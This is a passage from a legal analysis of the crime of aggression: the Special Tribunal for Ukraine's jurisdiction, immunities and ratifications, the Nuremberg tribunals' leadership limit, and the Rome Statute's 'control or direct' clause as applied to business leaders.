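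Ukraine's Prosecutor General also supplies the cases by referring files to the Tribunal's prosecutor and asking for an investigation of named people. The Tribunal's prosecutor decides independently whether there is a reasonable basis to go ahead, and must give Ukraine written reasons for refusing. Once the Tribunal has tried someone, Ukrainian courts cannot try that person again for the same conduct.

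### Whom the Tribunal can charge

The Tribunal's Statute copies the definition of the crime of aggression, including the leadership clause, word for word from Article 8 bis, but it limits who can be convicted in two ways. First, the Tribunal can try only those "who bear the greatest responsibility" for the aggression against Ukraine, so some people who meet the leadership test may still be too minor to charge. Second, Article 4 applies the leadership test to everyone who "planned, instigated, ordered or committed, or attempted to commit" the crime, but does not list people who helped. The ICC could treat a defence minister who had only found the money for an invasion as an accomplice, but to convict the same minister, the Tribunal's prosecutor would have to show that the minister had helped to plan the invasion or had done one of the other acts listed.

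National courts are responsible for cases against lower-ranking people, and Ukraine has been holding its own aggression trials. According to the agreement's preamble, one reason for creating the Tribunal was to avoid duplicate prosecutions of the same people.

The drafters left out Article 8 bis's seven examples of acts of aggression. Instead, judges deciding whether there was an act of aggression must take into account the General Assembly's 1974 definition and its resolutions on Ukraine, several of which condemn Russia for aggression. Defence lawyers are likely to complain that this answers part of the question in advance, but the judges must still make the finding themselves, and the prosecutor must still prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

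A separate provision covers amnesties. If a peace deal promised Russian leaders that nobody would prosecute them, that promise would not stop the Tribunal.

### A sitting president

The Tribunal cannot try Russia's president while he is in office, although published accounts differ on this point. It can still take substantial steps short of a trial.

International law gives officials two kinds of immunity from other countries' courts. Functional immunity covers what any official does in an official capacity and continues after they leave office. Personal immunity belongs only to a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister. It covers everything they do, private or official, but ends when they leave office. Article 23(4) of the Tribunal's Statute removes functional immunity. Under Article 23(5), if the accused holds one of those three offices, the Pre-Trial Judge "shall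 not confirm the indictment" and must suspend the case until the accused leaves office or their state waives the immunity.

The prosecutor could investigate a serving Russian president, collect evidence and draw up an indictment, but could not use "measures of constraint" such as a compulsory summons. The judge would then put the indictment on hold. Until it is confirmed, the Tribunal cannot issue an arrest warrant or, under Article 28, hold a trial in the president's absence. The case could resume as soon as the president resigned.

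Iryna Mudra, deputy head of Zelenskyy's office, gave a more optimistic account on the day of the signing. According to European Pravda's *Ukrainian President's Office explains how special tribunal on Russian aggression will work* (2025), she pointed out that the Statute does not mention personal immunities and said that even Russia's current leaders would not escape responsibility. Article 23(5), which suspends these cases, does avoid the term, but it has the same effect as personal immunity. Article 4(2) can also mislead. Under it, being head of state does not relieve a defendant of criminal responsibility, but that rule concerns guilt, and Article 23(5) still governs when the court may proceed.

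The restriction applies to only three offices. A Russian defence minister or chief of the general staff could face a confirmed indictment, an arrest warrant and a trial in absentia while still in office, so people of that rank are the most likely first defendants. Anyone convicted in absentia can demand a new trial in person.

The ICC has no such restriction, and it issued its warrant for Putin while he was president. The difference comes from where each court gets its power. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, ordered Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for Congo's serving foreign minister. It ruled that serving foreign ministers are immune from foreign national courts, though not necessarily from "certain international criminal courts". Quénivet (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities*,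 argues that a tribunal using Ukraine's territorial jurisdiction closely resembles a foreign national court, so the drafters were right to apply the same immunity. On this reasoning, Ukraine could not give the tribunal the power to try a serving Russian president because its own courts lack that power.

Others took the opposite view before the Statute was settled. Just Security's series *The Case for Creating a Special Tribunal*, written by supporters of a tribunal, includes an article on why personal immunities should not apply to it. That argument is stronger for a tribunal backed by the whole United Nations than for one set up by a regional organisation and a single state.

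Quénivet also describes a disagreement between two specialists on aggression over how much the compromise weakens the Tribunal. McDougall thinks the lack of arrest warrants for serving leaders reduces its power to deter and condemn. Trahan answers that even an unenforceable indictment carries a strong message. The case of Slobodan Milošević gives Trahan some support, since his indictment as Yugoslav president seems to have damaged his authority at home. But a judge had confirmed that indictment, and under Article 23(5) the Tribunal's judge could not confirm one against a serving leader. It is also unsettled whether publishing such an indictment would itself count as a measure of constraint.

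The removal of functional immunity can also be challenged. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, only recently added aggression to its draft list of crimes for which former officials lose that protection, and some governments dispute the list. A former Russian president's lawyers would certainly raise this. Quénivet accepts that the point is contested but thinks the law is moving toward the Tribunal's position.

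### Money, members and sixteen ratifications

On 15 May 2026, in Chișinău, Moldova, 34 Council of Europe members, Australia, Costa Rica and the European Union adopted an agreement to create a Management Committee, which will fund the Special Tribunal for Ukraine and elect its judges and prosecutor. States outside the Council of Europe can also join the agreement, which binds only those that do. Twelve Council of Europe members, including Hungary, Serbia and Turkey, did not join in May. The Netherlands will host the Tribunal's first phase in The Hague, according to the Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine*.

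The agreement can enter into force only after participating governments complete their own procedures, which usually means a vote in parliament. Estonia's parliament voted first, on 11 February 2026, three months before the meeting in Chișinău. Ukraine's voted on 25 November, and Zelenskyy signed the law three days later. This made Ukraine the tenth state to finish, after Britain, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, according to BlackSeaNews' *Зеленський підписав закон про приєднання України до Керівного комітету Спецтрибуналу*, a Ukrainian news report of 30 November.

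Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said on 27 November that the Tribunal needed at least six more ratifications. He said that 39 states and organisations were now willing to join, two more than in May, according to Pressorg24's *До запуска Спецтрибунала по агрессии РФ не хватает 6 ратификаций* (2026). Six more ratifications would make sixteen, the figure Ukrainian officials use, but the ministers' decision in the Council of Europe's *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026) requires a number "higher than 16", or seventeen if taken literally.

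Even with the required number, the agreement cannot enter into force until the participating governments accept the budget and the largest contributors consent. Germany, France and Italy, which are probably among those contributors, had not finished their procedures by the end of November. Moving from the first phase of work to the second will later require a two-thirds majority that includes every major contributor. The Tribunal's designers avoided the Security Council's veto, but each major contributor will be able to block both steps. The agreement also ends if the money for the next twelve months runs out and cannot be replaced.

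### The charge of selectivity

The Tribunal can try people for aggression against only one country, Ukraine, and critics ask why Iraq, for example, never had such a court. Britain joined the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many international lawyers consider unlawful, and no American or British leader has been tried for it. The criticism is stronger because France and Britain are both prospective members of the Management Committee. They support a court that can try Russian leaders without Russia's consent, but within the same twelve months they resisted an amendment that would have let the ICC try French and British leaders on the same basis.

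Defenders of the Tribunal answer that the ICC cannot prosecute the aggression against Ukraine, so the alternative to a selective court is no court. They can add that the Tribunal's legal basis is not unique to Ukraine. Any invaded state has territorial jurisdiction and could make a similar agreement, although few would find three dozen governments willing to pay for a tribunal.

The membership lists support the Tribunal's defenders better than either of these arguments does. Of the 36 countries that backed the Tribunal's management agreement in May 2026, 27 had also belonged to the Group of Friends that wanted the ICC's rules widened for everyone. France and the United Kingdom can fairly be accused of wanting one law for Russia and another for themselves, but Germany, Poland, Sweden and most of the others cannot.

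Of the eight members of the Group of Friends from outside Europe (Chile, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Palestine, Sierra Leone, Timor-Leste, Vanuatu and Zambia), only Costa Rica joined the Tribunal's agreement in May. The other seven wanted a general rule against aggression but had not signed up to a court for a single case. Some may have stayed out because of the cost, or because a European organisation runs the Tribunal. Moldova's foreign minister, Mihai Popşoi, said in Chișinău that the Tribunal needed more states to join if it was to have the widest possible legitimacy.

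## How the Nuremberg trials limited aggression to leaders

The leadership clause that Ukraine's Special Tribunal copied from the Rome Statute originated at Nuremberg. The law the Allies wrote for the trials covered anyone who took part in an aggressive war, but American judges limited the charge to leaders in 1948 because they feared it would otherwise reach most of the German population. Their test was looser than the one now in Article 8 bis. They said it could cover industrialists, although they never convicted any of aggression.

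### Two laws without a limit

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed the London Charter on 8 August 1945 to create the International Military Tribunal, which tried the surviving Nazi leaders. Article 6 made it a "crime against peace" to plan, prepare, initiate or wage an aggressive war, or to join a common plan to do so. The article did not mention rank. Lemos points out in *Is Aggression a Leadership Crime?* that it even made accomplices in the common plan responsible for what others did to carry it out.

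The same four powers governed occupied Germany through the Control Council, which enacted Law No. 10 on 20 December 1945 so that each could hold further trials in its own zone. The law was broader still, covering any person, "without regard to nationality or the capacity in which he acted", who committed a crime against peace, helped with it, "took a consenting part" in it or was connected with plans for it. For crimes against peace only, it also deemed people guilty if they had held a high political, civil or military position in Germany or an allied country, or a "high position in the financial, industrial or economic life" of such a country.

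Taken literally, that clause would have made the chairman of a large bank guilty of aggression simply for holding the job, but no American court read it that way. Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law*, reports that the prosecutors also disclaimed the literal reading, although they once argued that a person in such a position should have to rebut the natural inferences from holding it. The judges rejected that argument too. The clause is still some evidence that the lawmakers of 1945 thought a financier or a factory owner could be guilty of aggression.

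### Leaders and followers in the first judgment

The International Military Tribunal gave its judgment on 30 September and 1 October 1946 and convicted twelve of its 22 defendants of crimes against peace. It looked at whether each defendant knew of Hitler's plans and took an active part. It convicted eight men of joining the common plan, requiring that each had either been so close to Hitler that he must have known of it or attended one of four secret meetings between 1937 and 1939 at which Hitler disclosed his intentions.

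The other four had taken part in particular wars without belonging to the inner circle. Walther Funk, the economics minister, had helped with the economic preparation for attacking Poland and the Soviet Union, although the judges found that he was "never a dominant figure". The judges also convicted Karl Doenitz, who commanded the submarines, although they described him as "a line officer performing strictly tactical duties". Wilhelm Frick and Arthur Seyss-Inquart had administered occupied territory.

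Two acquittals mattered more for business. Hjalmar Schacht had been a central figure in German rearmament, but the judges held that rearmament was not criminal in itself and that the prosecution had not proved he knew it was meant for aggressive war. Albert Speer took over the armaments industry after all the wars had started. The judges held that his factories helped the war effort "in the same way that other productive enterprises" did, and that this did not amount to waging war.

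The judges also wrote that Hitler could not have made war by himself and had needed the cooperation of "statesmen, military leaders, diplomats, and business men". They held that being used by Hitler did not make those who knowingly cooperated innocent.

### Two cases against industry

The United States then held twelve more trials in Nuremberg before its own military tribunals. Prosecutors charged crimes against peace in four of them.

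| Trial | Defendants | Ruling on crimes against peace | Convicted of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krupp | 12 directors and managers of the steel and arms firm | April 1948 | None |
| Farben | 23 directors and managers of the chemical company | July 1948 | None |
| High Command | 14 senior officers | October 1948 | None |
| Ministries | 21 defendants, mostly ministers, diplomats and officials | April 1949 | Five, but the tribunal later set aside two of the convictions |

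In the Krupp case, the prosecutors alleged that the firm had conspired to rearm Germany since 1919, before the Nazis took power, and that this plot later merged with theirs. The judges dismissed the aggression charges as soon as the prosecution had finished presenting its case. They cited the earlier ruling that Speer had not waged aggressive war by running all German arms production, and reasoned that the directors of one arms firm could hardly be guilty of it.

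Judge Anderson explained more fully in a separate opinion that the defendants had no say in the policies behind the war, and no control over the armed forces or how they fought it. Gustav Krupp, who had run the firm in the 1930s, was not on trial because he had lost his mental faculties. Judge Wilkins would have been willing to treat him as a leader. According to Lustig (2011), in *The Nature of the Nazi State*, Wilkins wrote in his memoirs that the ruling "would have been quite different" if Gustav Krupp or the firm itself had been on trial.

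I.G. Farben was Germany's dominant chemical company, with 187,700 staff in 1942, and it produced synthetic rubber, petrol and nitrogen that the armed forces needed. The defendants at its trial were nineteen members of its managing board and four other senior men. United States Military Tribunal VI's *Decision and Judgment of the Tribunal, Statement by Judge Hebert, and Sentences* (1948) distinguishes waging a war from planning, preparing and initiating it. For these earlier stages, the judges did not require a defendant to be a leader, so anyone who knew of Hitler's plan and helped prepare for the war could be guilty.

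The prosecution's strongest case was against Carl Krauch, who sat on Farben's board and held posts in the Four Year Plan, Hermann Goering's programme to ready the German economy for war. In April 1939 Krauch sent Goering a report on fuel, rubber, explosives and chemical weapons that urged Germany to build up its war potential. But the report's target date for fuel was 1943, and the judges thought this "scarcely an indication" that he knew Germany planned to attack Poland that autumn. They also noted that Farben and the British firm ICI kept building a dyestuffs plant together in England until the last days of August 1939. They concluded that Krauch and his colleagues had knowingly rearmed Germany, but that the evidence did not prove they knew the purpose was aggression.

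The remaining charge against the Farben directors was waging war. They had kept their factories running after September 1939, as other manufacturers had. Law No. 10 set no lower limit on who could be charged, and the judges worried that it would cover the soldier on the battlefield, the farmer who grew more food for the army and the housewife who saved fat for munitions. Prosecutors could then have charged "the entire manpower of Germany" at their discretion. The judges called it unthinkable to condemn the majority of Germans, and they did not believe that a private citizen should have to decide in the middle of a war whether his government was the aggressor. They could find no "rational mark dividing the guilty from the innocent" among people below those who had led the country into war. They therefore limited the crime of waging war to people "responsible for the formulation and execution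 of policies", and classed the Farben directors as followers.

The worry was reasonable, but there were other ways to meet it. The Ministries judges required participation to be substantial, and on that ground they acquitted the diplomat Ernst Woermann over Czechoslovakia, where he had done little more than order the seizure of equipment and files from the Czech Foreign Office. The same rule would have cleared the farmer and the housewife without clearing the board of Farben. (It would have been less help with soldiers, who do the actual fighting.)

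The Farben judges also claimed to keep the boundary where the International Military Tribunal had set it, below "the planners and leaders". But their list of those leaders includes Funk and Doenitz, whom that tribunal had described quite differently.

### High Command and the policy level

The Farben rule applied only to waging war, but three months later the judges in the High Command case extended it to every form of the crime. The defendants had commanded armies or served on senior staffs, and several had worked on the plans for particular invasions. But the judges held that officers "below the policy level" did not commit the crime by planning campaigns, preparing the means to carry them out, or fighting on orders. All the defendants fell below that level, so the judges dismissed the aggression charges.

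The judges in the High Command trial gave two reasons for limiting the crime to leaders. The first was that an attack is lawful or unlawful because of the policy behind it, so the guilt should belong to those who make the policy. The second was that international custom had not yet developed far enough to treat officers as criminals if they neither made nor influenced policy. On this view, a chief of staff would not be guilty merely because he drew up the plan for an invasion. A prosecutor would have to show that he had some power over the decision to go to war.

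Telford Taylor, who directed the American prosecutions, thought the High Command result was impossible to reconcile with the International Military Tribunal's judgment. The Tribunal had convicted Doenitz, who commanded submarines, but the High Command judges acquitted Admiral Otto Schniewind, chief of the naval staff in which the plan to invade Norway and Denmark had originated. As Heller recounts, Taylor asked whether Doenitz had been any more of a policy maker than Schniewind. Nobody seems to have found a good answer. One can defend the policy-level rule on principle, but it is hard to present it as a summary of what the Allies had already done.

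### The power to "shape or influence"

To decide who was at the policy level, the High Command judges looked past rank and status to a person's "power to shape or influence the policy of his State". The Ministries judges adopted the same test, which made theirs the only one of the four trials in which anyone met it and was convicted. (At Kampala, governments chose "control or direct" instead.)

The judges gave more weight to an official's actual power than to his title, so two officials who did similar work could receive different verdicts. Hans Lammers, who ran Hitler's chancellery, signed the decree that appointed Hans Frank governor of occupied Poland, and the judges convicted him of waging aggressive war. Wilhelm Stuckart held many posts in the administration of the occupied territories and drafted decrees for them, but the judges acquitted him of that charge. Heller attributes the difference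 to Lammers's ability to influence Nazi policy, which Stuckart lacked.

The judges also decided separately for each war whether a defendant could influence policy. They found that Ernst von Weizsaecker, the senior Foreign Office official under the minister, could influence policy on Czechoslovakia, and convicted him of helping to prepare that invasion by deceiving the Czechs, the French and the British about German intentions. They later reversed this conviction on the facts. They also found that he had no such influence over the invasions of Denmark and Norway. The same person could therefore count as a leader for one war but not for another. That seems right for a test based on power, but it requires a court to work out who could influence each decision.

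The tribunals disagreed about whether a defendant had to have helped make policy. The Farben formula required him to be responsible for policy, which implies that he had helped to make it. In High Command and Ministries, it was enough that he had the power to influence policy and then took a substantial part in the war, whether or not he had used his influence on the decision itself. Paul Koerner, Goering's deputy in the Four Year Plan, is the clearest example of this second approach. After the decision to invade the Soviet Union, he and Goering set up a staff to manage the economic side of the campaign. The Ministries judges convicted him for that work because he did it from a position of real authority.

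The difference mattered most for businessmen. Under the Farben rule, an arms manufacturer who had played no part in bringing a war about could supply it for years without being guilty of waging it. Judge Anderson took a stricter view in the Krupp case. He thought a private citizen might be guilty if he had known of the aggressive plans beforehand and helped carry them out, but not if he had only answered a call to help after the fighting began.

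### The duty to act on knowledge

If having influence was enough for liability, failing to use it could be a crime. The High Command judges said that someone at the policy level who learns that a war will be aggressive only after the decision to attack is criminally responsible if he could have influenced the policy and did nothing. The Ministries judges agreed that a person who knew a war of aggression was coming had to use whatever powers he had to prevent it.

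The judges limited the duty to object when they considered von Weizsaecker's conduct. An official's objection did not have to succeed. Von Weizsaecker had protested against the invasion of Poland without success, and the judges refused to count his failure against him. He could also keep his protest inside the government. They held that he committed no crime by failing to warn the Soviet Union of the coming attack, since a warning would have cost the lives of German soldiers serving in good faith.

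Judge Powers dissented, arguing that nobody could commit a crime against peace by inaction and that "something affirmative" was necessary. His position avoids the difficulty of proving what an official in a dictatorship could realistically have achieved by speaking up. The majority's position fits a leadership crime better, since it would be odd to single people out for their power and then ignore what they failed to do with it.

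The tribunals offset this broad duty with a strict standard of knowledge. The Ministries judges acquitted Otto Dietrich, the Reich press chief, although they thought it "entirely likely" that he had a strong inkling of what was coming. They also required a defendant to understand that the war was unlawful, so an honest mistake about the law would excuse him. At the ICC, it normally would not. Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, the finance minister, was acquitted on this charge because the prosecution could not prove that he knew the wars he was financing were aggressive.

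### Were the Farben directors followers?

None of the American tribunals ruled out convicting an industrialist. The Farben judges included the "industrial" field among those in which policy makers might work, and the Krupp judges wrote that they did "not hold that industrialists, as such" could never be guilty. France charged the steel magnate Hermann Roechling, whom the Americans had considered trying, with crimes against peace. The United Nations' *Historical Review of Developments relating to Aggression* (2003) covers his prosecution. Two French courts judged the case in turn, and the second considered, among other issues, whether he had taken a leading part.

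Whether the Farben directors were followers depends partly on how much weight to give the testimony of Georg von Schnitzler, who headed the company's commercial committee. He gave interrogators 45 statements after his arrest in May 1945. In one he said the foreign policies of the Nazis and of Farben had been "largely inseparable" for twelve years, and that the company was "largely responsible for Hitler's foreign policy". *Capitalism's Victor's Justice?* (Baars 2013) cites an American report in which he called Farben "completely responsible". He also said the company and all of heavy industry had known by June or July 1939 that Hitler would invade if Poland refused his demands.

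The judges of United States Military Tribunal VI distrusted von Schnitzler's statements. They found that he had spoken voluntarily, but that the collapse of his country and his firm had left him "somewhat mentally confused" and eager to tell his interrogators what they wanted to hear. He later corrected some of his statements. Because he did not testify, the defence could not cross-examine him, so the judges would not use his statements against anyone else. Heller objects that they "simply ignored" his admissions and perversely treated his cooperation as a reason to doubt them. The first complaint is unfair, because the judges discussed the statements at some length. The second has more force, since cooperative witnesses are often truthful. But von Schnitzler's claim that his own company ran Hitler's foreign policy was a very large one, and it needed support from better evidence.

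In February 1933 about 25 businessmen met Hitler at Goering's villa in Berlin, and Farben afterwards gave 400,000 marks to his election campaign, the largest contribution from any of the firms present. The prosecutors treated this as the start of an alliance. They drew on Franz Neumann, a political scientist and wartime American intelligence analyst, who had described Nazi Germany as a loose partnership between party, army, bureaucracy and industry. Lustig argues that the judges instead pictured an all-powerful state with companies beneath it, in which a company director could hardly be anything but a follower. Her point helps to explain why the judges gave so much weight to Goering's threat in 1936 to seize firms that did not cooperate.

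Later historians have accepted the judges' conclusion more readily than their reasoning. Peter Hayes, whose work Lustig cites, found little sign that Farben had "sought, encouraged, or directed" the conquest of Europe. In his account, the state made the company steadily more military after 1936, rather than coming under the company's influence, and the firm reacted opportunistically to Hitler's successes. That would be a poor basis for calling its directors leaders under the Farben formula. The question is closer under the "shape or influence" test, which depends on what they could have done.

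Paul Hebert, one of the Farben judges, thought the directors could have done a good deal. He joined in the acquittals, but in a separate opinion he rejected their claim of duress, because Farben had influenced events many times when it wanted to. He had intended to dissent until almost the day before the judgment. In his private notes he wrote that men in the defendants' positions must have known what Hitler intended.

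He changed his mind mainly because of precedent. In his opinion, which the Mazal Library reproduces online, he wrote of the "necessity for bowing" to the acquittals of Schacht, Speer and the Krupp officials. He thought the prosecution had proved participation in rearmament "with reckless disregard of the consequences", but the earlier cases required actual knowledge. He called the evidence so close as to cause real concern about whether the court had done justice.

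Hebert also doubted that a court could have acquitted a single person who had known everything the company as a whole knew and done everything it did. But the knowledge was spread among many people, and the prosecutors had to prove what each defendant knew. A law aimed at the heads of any large company, including an AI developer, would run into the same obstacle unless it made them responsible for finding out what others in the company knew.

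### Did the first judgment reject a leadership limit?

All four American tribunals claimed to follow the International Military Tribunal. Lemos, a law professor at the University of Coimbra, argues that they departed from it, and that under the original rule anyone who knowingly contributed to an aggressive war could be guilty.

Besides the convictions of Funk and Doenitz, Lemos cites those of Alfred Rosenberg, whom the legal scholar Carrie McDougall describes as a middling party functionary, and Admiral Erich Raeder, who carried out Hitler's directives but did not formulate them. He also cites the judges' statement that "the relation of leader and follower does not preclude responsibility", any more than it does in organised crime. The Charter ruled out superior orders as a defence to any of its crimes, including aggression, and Lemos infers that anyone ordered to commit these crimes had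 a duty to refuse, whatever their rank.

In December 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the Charter and the judgment. In Lemos's view, this gives them more authority in customary international law than anything the later tribunals wrote. But when the International Law Commission restated those principles in 1950, it commented that "waging" a war referred only to high-ranking military personnel and high state officials. Lemos replies that the Commission supported its other comments with passages from the judgment but cited none for this one because none existed.

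The judges of 1946 laid down no leadership rule, but that does not mean they would have convicted a sergeant. Every defendant before them was a minister, a senior commander or a prominent figure in the Nazi state, and the followers they had in mind were statesmen, generals, diplomats and businessmen. They considered a defendant's position as well as his knowledge. They acquitted the radio propagandist Hans Fritzsche partly because he had never achieved "sufficient stature" to attend the conferences at which Hitler planned the wars.

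Justice Robert Jackson, who negotiated the London Charter for the United States and then led its prosecution team, gives Lemos's opponents some support. In his report on the negotiations, which Lustig quotes, he wrote that the Charter assumes that "statesmen of the several states have a responsibility for international peace". But one negotiator's account is weaker evidence than the text all four governments signed, and the statesmen's duty does not by itself excuse the people who helped them.

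Lemos assumes that the ordinary rules on accomplices apply to aggression unless someone can show an exception, and he finds none before 1948. The High Command judges assumed instead that the crime was new and covered only the ranks that custom already covered. On either assumption, the Rome Statute's definition of the crime binds only the ICC, and national legislatures remain free to go further. Several countries in Eastern Europe punish aggression under criminal codes that contain no leadership requirement.

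## What "control or direct" requires and whether it reaches business leaders

The Nuremberg judges' test of leadership was the power to "shape or influence" policy. At Kampala, governments replaced it with the power to "control or direct" what a state does. The new test sounds stricter, but nobody knows how much stricter it is, because the ICC has never tried a case of aggression. Nikola Hajdin, a legal scholar, notes in *The Actus Reus of the Crime of Aggression* that the court's judges will have no comparable case law to guide them.

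The greatest doubt about the "control or direct" test is whether it covers people outside government. Most scholars who have addressed this think it excludes company directors, but Hajdin, in *Responsibility of Private Individuals for Complicity in a War of Aggression*, argues that a few could meet it. The two sides disagree about whether control means the power to give orders or only the power to make a necessary difference. Anyone adapting the clause for AI company executives would have to choose between these two meanings.

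### From "leader or organizer" to "control or direct"

In a 1996 draft code of international crimes, the International Law Commission limited aggression to "leaders" and "organizers". It explained in its commentary, which Hajdin quotes in Just Security's *Complicity in a War of Aggression*, that these were people with enough power to be "in a position potentially to play a decisive role". It counted members of the government and senior figures in the armed forces, diplomacy, political parties and industry as possible leaders, so an industrialist could qualify without holding public office.

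Germany proposed "control or direct" in February 1997, during the talks that led to the Rome Statute. According to Hajdin's *The Leadership Clause in the Crime of Aggression* in Just Security, the German delegation thought the phrase suited modern states better. Nerlich (2017), in *The Crime of Aggression and Modes of Liability*, reports that negotiators worried more specifically that the old test would cover "a very large circle of persons" in a democracy, where members of parliament, party donors and newspaper owners all try to influence policy and are supposed to do so.

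Some states still preferred "shape or influence". In September 2003 Cuba suggested covering people who control or direct a state's "political, economic, or military actions". Including "economic" would have made it slightly easier to charge a banker, who would still have had to control the state's economic action and not just a bank. The proposal failed. Heller (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of the Crime of Aggression?*, counts this as a missed opportunity, because any of the wider versions would have given more people a reason to fear prosecution.

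The negotiators believed that "control or direct" was the Nuremberg rule. While they were still drafting, Heller (2007) argued in *Retreat from Nuremberg* that the tribunals had considered a control test and rejected it. The Ministries case supports this. Ernst von Weizsaecker's lawyers argued that he could be guilty only if he had controlled policy, and the judges rejected that argument. They convicted him over Czechoslovakia even though "his part was not a controlling one", and later reversed that conviction for other reasons.

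The best evidence for the negotiators comes from Justice Jackson. In remarks published in 1952, which Hajdin quotes, he said that nobody drafting the Nuremberg Charter had thought of anyone as waging aggressive war except "topmost leaders who had some degree of control over its precipitation and policy". But he was speaking several years after the drafting, and "some degree of control" is not a demanding standard. Heller is right about the history. That does not settle whether the change was a mistake, and the worry about democracies was reasonable.

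### Reading the clause word by word

The "position" need not be an office. Unlike Control Council Law No. 10, Article 8 bis contains no list of high posts, so a person with real power and no title could qualify. The Elements of Crimes, the checklist that the ICC Review Conference adopted with the definition, treats holding the position and taking part in the aggression as separate requirements, and the prosecutor has to prove both. In the invented state of Arvenia, a junior planner who designed the whole invasion of Tolm would not meet the position requirement.

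**"Effectively"** does not require complete control, so several people can share it, according to Nerlich, who was a legal adviser at the ICC but wrote in a personal capacity. Only a dictator has complete control, and arguably none of the Nuremberg defendants had that much power over Germany's war-making. If complete control were required, nobody would qualify in a country where parliament, the courts and the cabinet check one another.

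The drafting record supports Nerlich here. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression* (2009) records a suggestion to write "persons" instead of "person" in Article 8 bis. Other delegations answered that the Rome Statute's general rules already dealt with the matter, and the text kept the singular. The footnote in the Elements then settled the question by allowing for several leaders. It sets no maximum and does not require them to have acted together. A prosecutor could therefore charge a whole war cabinet, as long as each member had real power. The clause would not cover a constitutional monarch whose command of the army is only formal, because the word "effectively" excludes such control.

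Nerlich goes further and suggests that the power to *shape* political and military decisions is enough, which would bring the clause back into line with the Nuremberg trials. This is harder to accept, because the negotiators could have used the word "shape" and chose a different one.

Heller and Hajdin both interpret "control" and "direct" using the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary on state responsibility. The commentary defines control as "domination over the commission of wrongful conduct", which requires more than oversight or "mere influence or concern". It defines directing as "actual direction of an operative kind", which excludes incitement and suggestion. Hajdin reads "direct" as command that comes close to absolute domination, and "control" as something looser, between domination and influence. Because "or" joins the two words, a prosecutor needs to prove only the easier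 one.

The Commission was writing about one state's power over another, so its definitions fit a cabinet badly. Few ministers dominate their own government, so requiring domination would in effect limit the clause to Nerlich's dictator. The definitions are more useful for the lower limit they set, since they exclude mere influence, which Heller and Hajdin agree is not control.

Nerlich points out that the last phrase, "the political or military action of a State", requires the accused to control what the state does in general, not the act of aggression itself. More people may have that power than took part in the decision to go to war. He accepts that there must be some connection with military force, so a minister who runs only cultural policy would not count.

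The words "or military" could also make the clause wider than the Nuremberg rule in one respect. A commander below the policy level, like those acquitted in the High Command case, has no control over political action but may well direct the state's military action, which is enough on the plain wording. Given the clause's history, the ICC's judges could still read into it a policy requirement that the text does not state.

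Article 8 bis refers to the action of "a State", and the Elements specify the state that committed the aggression. Leaders who help another state's aggression could therefore hardly be principal offenders, because they run their own states and not the attacking one. Heller's examples are the American authorisation of Indonesia's invasion of East Timor and South Africa's part in Southern Rhodesia's attacks on Zambia. Such leaders might be accomplices, because Article 25(3 bis), which limits who can be an accomplice, also refers only to "a State" and could be read as covering the leaders of any state. Heller disagrees with that reading, and adds that a leader who knew the point was doubtful would hardly be deterred. A president who lets an ally launch an invasion from his or her territory is liable in any case, because Article 8 bis lists lending territory for an attack as an act of aggression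 by the lending state.

### Accomplices have to be leaders too

A dealer who sells rifles to a militia in order to help it massacre villagers can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity, whatever the dealer's rank or nationality. If the same dealer sells shells to Arvenia for its invasion of Tolm, Article 25(3 bis) prevents the ICC from treating the sale as complicity in aggression unless the dealer is also a leader. The drafting group of the ICC Assembly of States Parties confirmed in 2007 that this was the provision's purpose, and in 2009 some delegations called the provision crucial to the structure of the definition.

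Article 25(3 bis) also makes the argument about industrialists more important. Heller observes that excluding them as principal offenders would do little harm if a court could still convict them of helping, but the article rules out such convictions.

Calderon-Meza, in *Non-State Accessories Will Not Be Immune from Prosecution for Aggression*, tries to reopen the question of whether non-state accomplices can be prosecuted. He argues that the amendments do not specify whether accomplices must be state officials, and that the Court should therefore apply its ordinary rules, under which a "significant" contribution to a crime can be enough for liability. His practical reason is that presidents may have immunity and company directors do not, so a court that could not try the president of a powerful state might at least try the head of the private military company that worked for it.

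His premise is correct, since nothing in Article 25(3 bis) requires an accomplice to be employed by the state. But the article does require the accomplice to be in a position to control or direct the state's action. The rule about significant contributions concerns how much help a person gave, so it cannot replace this requirement about the person's position.

Other commentators have the opposite worry, that the leadership limit leaves no room for accomplices. The ICC treats someone as a principal offender if they had control over the crime, meaning that they could have frustrated it by withdrawing. If only people who control the state can be guilty of aggression, then perhaps all of them are principals. Kai Ambos, a German professor of criminal law, has described the effect of applying the accomplice rules as "virtually nil". Nerlich replies that this would turn a provision on all forms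 of participation into a provision on one. He argues that controlling the state's action is different from controlling the particular crime, so a minister with real power over war and peace might have only an indirect part in a given invasion, which would make her an accomplice. This seems right, and it means that Article 25(3 bis) leaves room for accomplices, but only among people who already count as leaders.

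### Can an industrialist control a state?

Heller objects to replacing the old "shape or influence" test with "control or direct" because of how the change affects private economic actors such as industrialists and bankers. They can plainly shape or influence a decision to go to war, but in 2007 he wrote that they "could never satisfy" a test of control or direction. By 2021 he had softened this a little and found it "difficult to imagine a modern situation" in which they would. He considers this a defect because rearmament needs money and factories, and a law that ignores the people who provide them loses some of its power to deter.

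Carrie McDougall, who wrote a leading book on the crime, reads the clause in much the same way but does not regret the result. As Hajdin quotes her, a typical industrialist may make the weapons for an act of aggression without exercising the kind of will that sets the state's political or military machinery in motion. An industrialist who does exercise that will is a leader for that reason, not because of making weapons. She applies the same test to religious leaders. Ayatollah Khomeini would have fallen within the clause because he held political power as ruler of Iran, while a cleric who only preached in favour of a war would not. McDougall thinks leadership means a "decisive say" over the state's political or military establishments, and that the crime exists to punish those who decide to use force.

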